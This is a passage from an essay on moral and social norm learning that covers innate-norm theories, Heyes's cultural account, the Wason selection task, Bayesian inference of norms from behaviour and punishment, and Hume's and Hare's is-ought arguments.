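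The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Nichols's statistical account shows how children could learn a similarly subtle distinction, between causing an outcome and allowing it, from ordinary evidence. Children also seem to get more relevant evidence than the premise implies. Clumsy children often hear "You should have looked where you were going", which teaches them about negligence. When siblings fight, their parents often have to judge claims of self-defence, and a parent who says that being pinched is no reason to throw a chair is teaching proportionality. It is less clear where a child would learn about double effect. But adults' reactions to trolley problems are not good evidence of what a four-year-old knows, because adults have had decades to learn. The second premise is also open to doubt, since a simple aversion to shoving people would produce the same reaction to pushing the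 man.

None of this shows that children hear enough. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what children can judge at a given age and what they had been exposed to before then. Heyes thinks this is the right kind of test, and faults Sripada and Stich for citing early development without applying it. Under her version, the poverty-wealth scheme, it is evidence of genetic inheritance if the environment contains too little usable information to explain an ability. If it contains enough, researchers can check whether the ability varies with people's opportunities to learn.

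Mikhail's view can accommodate differences between cultures. Sripada and Stich list him among several theorists who have borrowed Chomsky's idea that children are born with a set of parameters, which experience then sets one way or another. Experience might have set the same parameters differently among the Semai and the Yanomamö. Chomsky's idea implies that children could not learn a language outside the range the parameters permit, and a moral grammar of this kind should likewise imply that children could not learn some moral codes. Nobody could ethically test this prediction by raising children under invented codes.

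### Norms as what "we" do

A third proposal, from Michael Tomasello, Hannes Rakoczy and Marco Schmidt, roots norms in shared intentionality, which *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes as the ability to take part in joint activities with shared goals and intentions. When two people carry a sofa, they share a goal and each has a role, and each knows that the other knows this. If one lets go to check his phone, the other can complain that he isn't doing his part. The complaint is about the role, so it would apply to anyone else at that end.

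Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) present their view as a middle way between the theory that children have a rich innate norm system and the theory that young children only track what is common and what is rewarded. They hold that ordinary processes produce norms, but that these processes already involve some grasp of correctness and success. A child who intends to do something can fail at it, and when she does it with others, she can also fail by a standard they share. Awareness of norms seems to develop alongside shared intentionality in the second year of life, when toddlers become sensitive to how "we" act.

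Shared intentionality would give a norm learner something that a classifier doesn't need. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that someone who represents a social norm must represent a policy that covers herself as well as others, as in the thought "We ought to do this." The newcomer at the office could know that people there take their shoes off without including herself, as a visiting researcher might. Once she thinks "we take our shoes off here", she has settled part of the norm's scope. She still has to find out whether "we" includes visitors and whether the rule applies on dry days, so shared intentionality would rule out some of her hypotheses but leave others open.

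*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* describes the theory's evolutionary account, in which changes in climate forced early humans to hunt and scavenge large game in small groups. Because they depended on their partners to survive, they came to care how those partners judged them. The standard view is that other apes have nothing comparable, but Persson, Sauciuc and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring shared intentionality* that researchers dispute both the nature and the scope of the ability. The dispute about apes has limited bearing here, because children might still need to share intentions in order to learn norms even if chimpanzees can share them too. It would be more damaging to the theory if children could use simpler means to do everything it explains.

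### Ordinary learning and a cultural tool

Heyes thinks that young children can learn to follow norms without special equipment. On her theory, early normative behaviour depends on implicit processes, which are mostly fast, automatic and unconscious. People share these processes with many other animals and use them for much else besides norms. A child learns to give because giving gets her hugs, just as she learns to reach because reaching gets her toys. She can also learn either act by watching another child be rewarded for it. After enough repetition, the act itself may come to feel good, so that she does it even when she expects no reward. This would explain intrinsic motivation without a built-in drive to follow rules.

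Enforcement can begin just as simply. Animals, including humans, tend to like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant. A child who sees someone do a thing in an unusual way may feel uncomfortable and become unfriendly. Her unfriendliness punishes the unusual behaviour, even though she doesn't intend to punish anyone and has no idea that there is a rule. So Heyes's young child has learned two descriptive regularities, what is common and what is rewarded, but has not yet learned a deontic status.

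Explicit thinking about norms becomes more important in middle childhood, when children begin to represent what other people expect, and then rules about what is allowed or required. Heyes calls this way of thinking a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental tool that children build through social interaction. Genes provide general capacities, such as memory and an interest in faces and voices, and culture shapes how children combine them into this tool, as it does for reading. On this view, children would get both the content of their norms and the idea of a norm from other people.

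She supports this with evidence that explicit thinking about norms varies with experience. Children in China start helping people they have seen help others at about age three, compared with five in Germany. In Western samples, children use words like "must" and "should" more often if their parents do. Scores on tests of moral reasoning rise steadily with years of formal education. These findings fit cultural learning, but they could have other explanations. Children also inherit their parents' genes, and tests that ask people to comment on dilemmas may partly measure how well they explain themselves.

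Heyes also argues that a system dedicated to norms should distinguish what is common from what is right, but people often don't. In one experiment, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool called a "stagnar" by seeing examples of various lengths and being told how good each one was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar blended what was common with what was good. In another, children between 4 and 13 disapproved of someone who didn't listen to the kind of music that was common in his group, and some said it wasn't allowed. These results are a problem for Sripada and Stich, but perhaps a small one, because what most people do is usually some evidence of what they require, and a system designed to find norms should use it. Heyes replies that calling such mistakes useful is an evasion unless one says when they would have been useful.

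Schmidt and colleagues accept much of Heyes's criticism of innate norm systems but think her alternative is too lean. They cite studies in which two- and three-year-olds took account of whether players had agreed on a game's rules, who owned an object, and whether an act expressed a preference or followed a norm. Many of these studies controlled for how familiar the actions were. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2023) replies that such studies usually test whether a prediction of shared intentionality comes true and rarely set up a case where her theory predicts the opposite. She makes the same criticism of experiments in which children protest at a puppet's mistakes.

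Evidence from the brain won't necessarily decide between these views. *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation* (Vogel and Lockwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which macaques learned which pictures led to juice for themselves, another monkey or neither. After damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, the monkeys could still learn what brought them juice. They kept their old preference for rewarding the other monkey over rewarding neither, but they could not acquire that preference for new pictures. Vogel and Lockwood conclude that the same learning algorithm can run in partly separate parts of the brain. Heyes agrees, and says that by "domain-general" she means the algorithm. So even the weak claim, that only the labels differ, is compatible with a brain region devoted to learning about others.

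### Reasoning about rules and about facts

A more direct way to look for special equipment is to give people the same logical problem about a fact and about a rule. Psychologists have mostly done this with the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In the standard version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the claim that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would disprove the claim. Most people choose E, often along with 4, and leave out 7.

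Now suppose each card describes a person at the office, with their location on one side and whether their shoes are on or off on the other. The rule is that anyone on the carpet must have their shoes off. The cards read "on the carpet", "in the lobby", "shoes off" and "shoes on". People find it much easier to see that they should check the person on the carpet and the person with shoes on, although the logical form hasn't changed.

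Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that rules like this evoke a "permission schema", a small set of inferences that people have learned for situations in which an action has a precondition:

- If someone takes the action, the precondition must be satisfied.
- If someone doesn't take the action, the precondition need not be satisfied.
- If the precondition is satisfied, the action may be taken.
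- If the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken.

The first and last inferences pick out the "on the carpet" and "shoes on" cards, while the other two explain why the remaining cards don't matter. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, describe the schema as more general than memories of particular cases but less general than formal logic. If so, people should do better even when a permission rule has no familiar content, as in "if one is to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P". Cheng and Holyoak found that they did, so familiarity with shoes and carpets can't be the whole explanation.

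Children show a similar advantage. *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) reports that nine-year-olds can solve the full task when it concerns permissions or obligations, and one early study suggests that children of six or seven can too. Researchers simplified the task for preschoolers. Denise Cummins told children either that all squeaky toy mice must stay in the house or that all squeaky mice were in the house, and asked which mice they should check. Sripada and Stich report that even three- and four-year-olds did substantially better with the rule than with the statement of fact. Paul Harris and María Núñez told children of the same ages that a girl had to wear an apron if she painted. The children could usually pick out the picture of her being naughty, in which she was painting without an apron.

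Leda Cosmides thinks these results reflect an evolved ability to detect cheaters in social exchange, people who take a benefit without doing what is required in return. This ability would be much narrower than a general capacity for norms. One of her examples was a rule that men who eat cassava root must have tattoos, but it is hard to see who benefits from the tattoo. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) objected that she had also made their theory look narrower than it was, since they had proposed schemas for permissions, obligations and causal relations. This breadth helps their theory as an account of reasoning in general, but it makes the permission schema less unusual.

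Others suspect that the effect comes from how the problem is presented rather than from the content of the rule. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance on Wason's Selection*, pointed out that Cheng and Holyoak's abstract permission problem included more extra detail than the standard problem used for comparison. Kroger and colleagues examined two other features that might matter, namely whether the problem spells out negatives such as "has not satisfied P" and whether it asks people to look for violations. If features like these make the task easier, they should do so whatever the rule is about.

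Noveck and O'Brien also distinguished between reasoning *from* a rule and reasoning *about* one. Participants in the vowel task don't know whether the claim is true and must use the cards to find out. In the carpet task, the rule is in force whatever the cards show, and participants only have to find out who is breaking it. The tasks given to Cummins's two groups of children differed in the same way. People may therefore do better with rules because they are answering an easier question, without using any inference reserved for norms. Yet the question changes because norms and factual claims differ in direction of fit. A colleague who stands on the carpet in boots breaks the shoe rule but does not refute it. The experiments may have revealed this difference without showing that people reason differently about norms.

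The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises this possibility against Heyes. She describes her gadget as a distinctive way of thinking, but he suspects that people think about a distinctive subject in the usual way. Heyes concedes that he may be right, and that people might reason about norms as they reason about causes. She finds the evidence for the permission schema persuasive, but acknowledges that few specialists would say it has defeated its domain-general rivals, such as the theory that people reason about everything by building mental models of the possibilities. She also notes that most of the evidence comes from Western participants and a single task.

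Her other reason is that thinking about norms resembles reading. Both take years of learning from other people and become so automatic with practice that people can't easily switch them off. This resemblance makes it plausible that explicit thinking about norms is a culturally learned skill. It is weaker evidence that the skill involves inferences of its own, since driving also becomes automatic.

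Even the permission schema may not give Heyes what she needs. Its four inferences also hold for causes that are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone doesn't start one. A person could use the same pattern to decide both where a fire is possible and who is allowed on the carpet.

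## The view that norms are inferred as hidden causes of behaviour

Norms are among the causes of what people do, so people may reason about them much as they reason about other causes. On this third view of norm learning, an observer sees only an action and infers how much of it is due to desires, which belong to one person, and how much to norms, which a group shares. For example, someone who carries her tray across a restaurant after lunch may like a clear table, or she may be doing what people there expect of each other. A concept learner who saw the five people in socks at the office would ask which other cases belong with them, whereas a learner on this view would ask why they took their shoes off.

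### Working backwards from an action

Psychologists call the general method inverse planning. The observer needs a prior over the hidden causes, a model of how someone with those causes would act, and Bayes' rule to combine them. If $c$ stands for the hidden causes, $s$ for the situation and $a$ for the action, then

$$P(c \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid c, s)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(a \mid c', s)\,P(c')}.$$

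The model of action usually assumes that people tend to do what is best for them, though not always:

$$P(a \mid c, s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(a, c, s)\big).$$

Here $U$ is the reward of an action minus its cost, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers its food, since otherwise the extra walk would make little sense. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards behind an agent's behaviour, is a closely related method with well-known errors of its own.

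To include norms, the observer adds a cause $N$ that everyone shares. With $m$ people, each with a desire $D_i$ and an action $a_i$,

$$P(N, D_1, \dots, D_m \mid a_1, \dots, a_m) \propto P(N) \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(D_i \mid N)\,P(a_i \mid D_i, N).$$

In this model, everyone shares one norm but each person has a separate desire, so evidence about the norm can accumulate across strangers. Suppose 80% of diners return their trays if there is a norm of doing so and 30% do if there isn't. Five returns in a row are then about 135 times as likely with the norm as without it. But this calculation assumes that people act independently when there is no norm. If an office has a soft carpet, five colleagues may be in socks because of the carpet rather than a rule, and an observer who overlooks the carpet will be much too confident that there is a norm.

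### A tray and a reproach

Suppose a traveller is eating in a cafeteria abroad and thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a norm that people return their trays. As before, she expects a diner to return his tray with probability 0.8 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. Then a diner gets up and leaves his tray on the table. The probability of that was 0.2 with the norm and 0.7 without it, so

$$P(N \mid \text{leaves}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.06}{0.55} \approx 0.11.$$

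Now a bystander scolds him. Most people keep quiet even when somebody breaks a norm, so the traveller gives this a probability of 0.3 with the norm and 0.02 without it:

$$P(N \mid \text{leaves, scolding}) = \frac{0.06 \times 0.3}{0.06 \times 0.3 + 0.49 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.018}{0.0278} \approx 0.65.$$

Her confidence in the norm has more than doubled since she sat down, although she hasn't seen anyone return a tray. If the bystander had said nothing, the probability of the norm would have fallen further, from 0.11 to 0.08. A learner that only counted trays would have one case against the norm and none in favour. The scolding also changes how likely she thinks it is that the next diner will return his tray. That probability began at 0.45, fell to 0.35 when the first diner left his tray, and rose to 0.62 after the scolding.

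The abandoned tray counts against the norm, even though people can break a norm without refuting it, because the traveller doesn't know whether the norm exists. If she had started out 99% sure that it did, the same tray would have lowered her confidence only to about 97%, and she would mostly have learned something about the diner.

### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong tested this in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) with 200 Americans recruited online. Each participant read two short illustrated stories. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the second, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. The first story involves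 an obligation to return trays, and the second a prohibition on littering. Tan and Ong chose norms that are common but not universal so that participants would have room to change their minds.

For each story, Tan and Ong randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of questions. In four sets, participants estimated the inputs to the inference, such as how likely the norm was to exist, or how likely Bailey was to return the tray if the norm existed but Bailey didn't want to. In the fifth, they judged the conclusions, such as how likely the norm was to exist once Bailey had left the tray and Casey had objected. Tan and Ong then put the inputs into several models and compared the results with the fifth group's conclusions.

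The three main models differ in how a norm affects what someone does:

- In the *fully connected* model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly.
- In the *joint effect* model, norms and desires both affect actions, but desires don't depend on norms. This roughly matches Kant's separation of duty from desire.
- In the *desire mediation* model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want, in line with Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

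Tan and Ong also tried two reduced models, one without norms and one without desires. Each model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements as follows.

| Model | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The ingredients favoured the fully connected model in both stories. Participants thought Bailey was more likely to want to return the tray if the norm existed, which conflicts with the joint effect model. They also thought the norm made Bailey more likely to return it whatever Bailey wanted, which conflicts with the desire mediation model. Yet in the tray story, the joint effect and desire mediation models both predicted the conclusions better than the fully connected model. The model with only desires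 did as well as the fully connected one, so on this measure the tray story gives little reason to think that people need norms in their explanation.

The littering story gave a clearer result. The desire mediation model treats littering mainly as evidence of a desire to litter, so its probability for the norm stays too high after Avery drops the paper. The fully connected model better matched the drop in participants' confidence. It also had the highest average correlation across the two stories, at 0.939, compared with 0.931 for the joint effect model and 0.905 for the desire mediation model. These differences are small for a test with two stories and four kinds of conclusion. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed in how they thought norms work, which would make it hard to identify a single model from averages.

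The direction of people's judgements is better evidence than the ranking of the models. In both stories, participants thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after a reproach, as the traveller did. But many were already sure the norm existed before anyone acted, so the experiment may be better evidence of how people revise their beliefs about familiar norms than of how they discover new ones. Tan and Ong recommended testing people in a less familiar setting.

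Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put 50 people in simulated communities with arbitrary rules, such as queueing in a zigzag, where a red X appeared on anyone who broke one. Counting only the best performance on each rule, people finished their task without a violation 88% of the time. Most participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. People can evidently work out norms they could not have known in advance. But the best performances may be far from typical, and people are not always right about how they learned something.

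### Constraints that depend on a relationship

Many norms depend on who people are to each other. Chen and colleagues extended inverse planning to such cases in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck can both bite from the same burrito, fetch a knife and divide it, or walk away. The cost of each option is the physical effort plus the discomfort, where

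$$\text{discomfort}(a \mid I) = \text{risk}(a)\,(1 - I)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $I$ is how intimate the relationship is, $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much the act exposes the two people to each other, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Biting from the same burrito would cause a couple almost no discomfort, but two new coworkers might prefer to cut it with a knife.

Participants who saw a pair share bites inferred that the two were close. They inferred this less strongly if the pair badly wanted the burrito or the knife was hard to get, because either would help explain the shared bites. When participants knew that the relationship was formal, they took the shared bites as stronger evidence that the pair loved the food. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in participants' beliefs. Neither a version without relationships nor one that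 linked risky acts directly to intimacy and ignored desire and effort could produce these patterns.

This is good evidence that people weigh wishes, physical obstacles and social constraints together. It is weaker evidence about how they learn the constraints, because the model has built into it that intimacy makes risky acts more comfortable. A language model also supplies the options the pair could have chosen and rates how risky each one is. A newcomer to a country might have to learn these things first. Discomfort also differs from a violation, since two coworkers who share a burrito may feel awkward without breaking any rule.

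### Learning from compliance alone

Tan and a new co-author went on to build simulated agents that learn norms by watching, in Oldenburg and Tan (2024), *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The agents live beside an orchard and a river, and eat apples that grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers, and others are "egalitarians". The norms include a prohibition on entering a cell with apples in someone else's territory, and an obligation for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty.

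Each agent assumes that the others know the norms and comply with them while also pursuing their own interests. This can be false, because the others may be newcomers too, but it spares the agent from working out what each of them believes. An agent that passes up apples it could easily have eaten thereby provides evidence of a norm. For each candidate norm $\nu$, the learner updates its confidence by

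$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto P_t(\nu)\,\pi(a \mid s, \nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, \nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s, a)\big),$$

where $Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ to someone who follows $\nu$.

In the first simulation, a learner with 68 candidate norms watched three experienced agents who followed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, while methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. The exception was the farmers' obligation to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers often had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the learner ended up only 40% confident in the norm. It often concluded that the norm did not exist, when the norm was only hard to follow.

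The learner also believed in far too many norms. By the end it had found 83% of the practised norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it confidently believed in were real. Some of the extras overlapped with real norms, while others came from accidental regularities in behaviour. For example, the learner decided that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone do so, but only because the cleaners kept the river cleaner than that. Scolding could not easily have corrected this mistake, because nobody ever had the chance to break the supposed norm without being scolded.

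Oldenburg and Tan then gave six agents limited lifespans and had a novice replace each one that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations could die out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, leaving less for others to learn from.

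In the last simulation, three novices had no established norms to learn. Each tried out norms that it thought might exist, took the others' behaviour as evidence, and gradually became more confident. They converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose, so their search for norms had in effect created them. Classification theory assumes a fixed distribution of examples, so it does not cover cases where learners create what they learn. But this can happen with words as well as norms. If enough children called foxes "dogs", the word would eventually include foxes.

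None of these agents punished another. Oldenburg and Tan wanted to study how agents learn the content of norms, and could design the agents with a motive to comply. They point out that among people, sanctions would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to follow it.

### What observers learn from punishment

The scolding in the cafeteria was strong evidence of a norm because it would have been so unlikely without one. But people also scold others because they are in a bad mood or hold a grudge. If this bystander is so irritable that she would have scolded the diner with probability 0.15 even without a norm, the traveller's confidence that there is one should rise only from 0.11 to 0.20. The traveller therefore has to judge both how readily the bystander scolds people and whether there is a norm about the tray.

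Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, modelled this double inference. An observer assumes that an authority chooses a punishment $p$ by weighing its effects on the target, on justice and on the authority. Leaving out some scaling constants,

$$U(p) = \alpha_{\text{target}}\,U_{\text{target}}(p) + \alpha_{\text{justice}}\,U_{\text{justice}}(p) + \alpha_{\text{self}}\,U_{\text{self}}(p).$$

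The weights $\alpha$ are the authority's motives, and $U_{\text{justice}}$ is highest when the punishment is proportionate to how wrong the act was. The observer infers both the motives and the wrongness from the authority's choice of punishment.

Radkani and colleagues controlled what participants believed beforehand by inventing societies in which, for example, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". The first experiment had 358 participants. If they knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice, punishment persuaded them that daxing was wrong, and harsher punishment persuaded them more. Punishment was less persuasive if they believed that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed that the act was not wrong mostly revised their opinion of the authority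 instead, seeing it as less just and more biased against the target.

A second experiment, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. People tended to learn more about the act when an ally punished it, presumably because an ally would need a good reason to punish. A third experiment, with 361 participants, varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. The model kept its settings from the first experiment, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the changes in people's beliefs about wrongness across the second and third. The correlation was 0.70 for a simple rule that linked more harmful punishments to worse acts.

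In a fourth experiment, three groups watched an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. People who began unsure about daxing but trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who had thought it wrong all along. People who had thought it harmless still disagreed with them about daxing, and now disagreed about the authority as well. Under the model, both sides had updated rationally, whereas if every punishment worked as a label reading "wrong", people who saw the same punishments should gradually come to agree.

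However, participants rated how wrong the act was, which doesn't separate whether they thought it was forbidden from whether they disapproved of it themselves. Someone who considers daxing harmless might see four people lose their jats and become quite sure that daxing is forbidden there, while thinking no worse of it. Leibo and colleagues, who hold that norms don't depend on what particular individuals believe, could count daxing as a violation even if half the onlookers thought the punishment absurd.

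### Feedback as a message

A learner who is praised or blamed herself could also treat this as a reward to seek or a punishment to avoid, or as a message about what the teacher wants. A child who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that this is a good way to get candy, or that it is the right thing to do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three sets of experiments on which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

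In the first, participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. A teacher who wants to convey which steps are right should reward every correct one. But a dog that only wants treats could then collect them forever by walking back and forth along the path, without ever reaching the house. To prevent this, the teacher would have to reward the dog only at the door, or punish it enough for turning back. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have created at least one such loop. One six-step loop through the garden would have earned the dog an average of 1.20 points, on a scale where the best single response was worth 1. A repeat with 80 new participants found similar results, whether the scale offered only physical feedback or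 only words.

Most participants fell into one of two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues interpret the second pattern as teaching which places were permissible. A dog rewarded for a step along the path therefore has to infer whether the step was correct or only permissible.

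People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones. This may be why a frown, which barely harms its target, can be enough to teach a norm.

If feedback is a message, norm learning looks more like classification again, because a treat works as a noisy label for "correct" or "allowed". The learner still has to know which of the two the teacher meant and whether to trust the teacher.

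### Is this still concept learning?

Norm learning shares much of its method with classification. Oldenburg and Tan define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation, which is formally a classifier. Their learner uses Bayes' rule to choose among candidate rules, as a word learner chooses among meanings. The difference is the set of candidates, which includes obligations with deadlines, rules for particular roles, and other people's desires and grudges. This fits the moderate claim that norm learning uses a shared algorithm with a special hypothesis space.

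The norm learner gets no labels and has to explain behaviour instead of sorting it, but that alone doesn't make her task distinctive, because people infer hidden causes in many other settings. If one guest is ill after a wedding, he may have a weak stomach, but if 20 are ill, the fish was probably bad. This inference separates individual causes from shared ones, as the norm learner's does. She also needs a much more elaborate model of where her evidence came from than a word learner does, but this looks like a difference of degree.

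Norm learning may be special in the kinds of structure people look for. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, propose that besides the intuitive theory they use to read minds, people have a second one, which they use to interpret social life in terms of roles and the rule-like expectations attached to them. If they are right, people can often predict behaviour without inferring desires. A customer knows roughly what a cashier will do next without knowing what the cashier wants. A single variable $N$ would represent this kind of knowledge poorly, though a learner could still acquire it by Bayesian inference.

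One objection is that the learner may not need a hidden cause. A program that tracked scoldings as well as trays could learn directly that abandoned trays lead to scoldings. The hidden cause is useful because it connects different kinds of evidence, so that one scolding changes what the traveller expects strangers to do with their trays. But a program that had observed thousands of cafeterias could learn that connection too, and it would then be hard to say whether it represented a norm or just predicted very well.

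The equations also contain little that makes $N$ a norm. $N$ is whatever makes people more likely to return their trays and to scold those who don't. Suppose the kitchen serves dessert only once the tables are clear. Diners who want dessert would return their trays and scold anyone who didn't, and the traveller might infer a norm when the diners only wanted dessert. This need not trouble Tan and Ong, who set out to model how people intuitively understand norms, not to say what norms are. The traveller could also add dessert to her list of possible causes and watch what people do on days when none is served. But even if she came to explain the diners' behaviour perfectly, she could still wonder whether she ought to return her own tray.

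## The view that no pattern in the facts settles what ought to be done

On the fourth view of norm learning, the traveller could not find out whether she ought to return her tray, no matter how much more she observed. Philosophers have reached this view through several arguments, some of which conflict.

### From "is" to "ought"

The best-known argument for this view comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (1740), he complained that writers on morality start with statements about what is and suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He wrote that "ought" expresses a new relation, so they should explain how it could follow from statements that don't contain it.

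For someone who learns from other people's verdicts, the argument would go like this:

1. Her labels record which acts certain people judged wrong.
2. That people judge an act wrong does not entail that it is wrong.
3. So even if she could predict all their future verdicts, she would know only what they judge wrong.
4. They may be mistaken.

One reply is that labelled examples don't settle what counts as a cat either. If a careless labeller called some foxes cats, a learner who trusts him will learn which animals he calls cats, rather than which animals are cats. No finite set of cat pictures entails what the next picture shows, so learning to classify never depended on entailment. If norms are different, it must be because a DNA test can check whether an animal is a cat, while it is unclear what could check whether an act is wrong except more people's verdicts.

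Hume argued that the wrongness of an act is not a fact we can find in the act itself. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until you look inside yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He also imagined an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that overtops and kills it. The sapling has destroyed its parent, just as a man who murders his father has, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that guilt cannot consist in such relations. To the objection that the sapling has no will, he replied that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This reply seems too quick, since a learner could count "did it by choice" among the facts and easily tell the murderer from the sapling. The murder example is harder to answer by adding facts, because however many the learner adds, she can still ask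 why they make the act wrong.

Hume's own theory leaves more room for classification than his argument about "ought" might suggest. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which he took to be perceptions in the mind. If vice is whatever arouses a certain kind of disapproval, a learner could find out what is vicious by recording disapproval. But she couldn't count all of it, because people dislike even an enemy's good qualities when those qualities hurt them. Hume held that a feeling is moral only when someone considers a character in general, apart from his own interests. The learner would have to work out which reactions came from that standpoint, and she would need a reason to think that standpoint is the one that matters.

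The English philosopher R. M. Hare drew a practical lesson from the gap. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he advised people who argue about what to do to keep value words out of the premise that states the facts, and to put them in the more general premise. The newcomer at the office might reason as follows:

- One ought to follow the rules of one's workplace.
- This office has a rule against outdoor shoes.
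- So I ought to take my shoes off.

She can learn the premise about the office by watching her colleagues, but not the one about workplaces in general. This rarely matters in an office, because most newcomers already accept something like the general premise, but it matters a great deal to someone who joins a gang and finds out that members must beat up informers.

The example also shows a limit of Hume's argument. "This office has a rule against outdoor shoes" is an "is" statement, so the is-ought gap doesn't prevent anyone from learning it. Colleagues who all condemn an act can hardly all be wrong that their office doesn't allow it, though they may be wrong that the act is bad.

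Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. John Searle argued in 1964 that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he has made a promise and so placed himself under an obligation, which means he ought to pay. A common reply is that an anthropologist could report that Jones did what these people call promising, and that they now hold him to it, without agreeing that he ought to pay. To agree, she would first have to accept the practice of promising. The philosopher Julius Kovesi complained that whenever an argument for the gap fails, the gap's defenders assume there must be another. That may be fair, but the gang member can see that he has two questions to answer without a general theory.

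### The shopping list and the detective

Direction of fit is a different way to separate norms from facts. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who goes around town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up with the same words. But if "butter" is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his record. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, while a norm is like the list because the world should match it.

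Learning norms by prediction may still be possible, even though a failed prediction is the learner's mistake and a broken norm is not. The detective could also try to work out what is on the list. If he sees the man pick up margarine, check his list and put the margarine back, he has good evidence that butter is on the list. His belief about the list should match the facts, even though the list is something the man's purchases should match. Similarly, a reproach made Tan and Ong's participants more confident in a norm that somebody had just broken.

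So people can find out what a norm is despite its direction of fit. Direction of fit does show that knowing about a norm differs from holding it, since a detective who knows that butter is on the shopping list has no reason to buy any.

Hume made a related argument from the fact that morality moves people to act. Reason discovers what is true or false, he said, but passions and actions are neither, so reason alone never moves anyone to act. Since morality does, its rules cannot be conclusions of reason. Critics can object that some people seem to recognise an obligation without being moved by it. Some philosophers also think that seeing a good reason to do something can itself move a rational person. Hume replied: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Even if virtue consisted of eternal truths, he argued, his opponents would still have to prove that knowing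 these truths must move every well-disposed mind.

### The missionary and Moral Twin Earth

If moral words don't simply describe, it may be possible to know what people apply them to without knowing what they mean. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that his grammar book translates one of their words as "good". They apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average, while he applies "good" to people who are meek and gentle. Hare thought the translation was still right, because both sides use their word to commend people. If the islanders' word just meant "bold collector of scalps", the missionary would have no disagreement with them, since he could accept that these people collect a lot of scalps.

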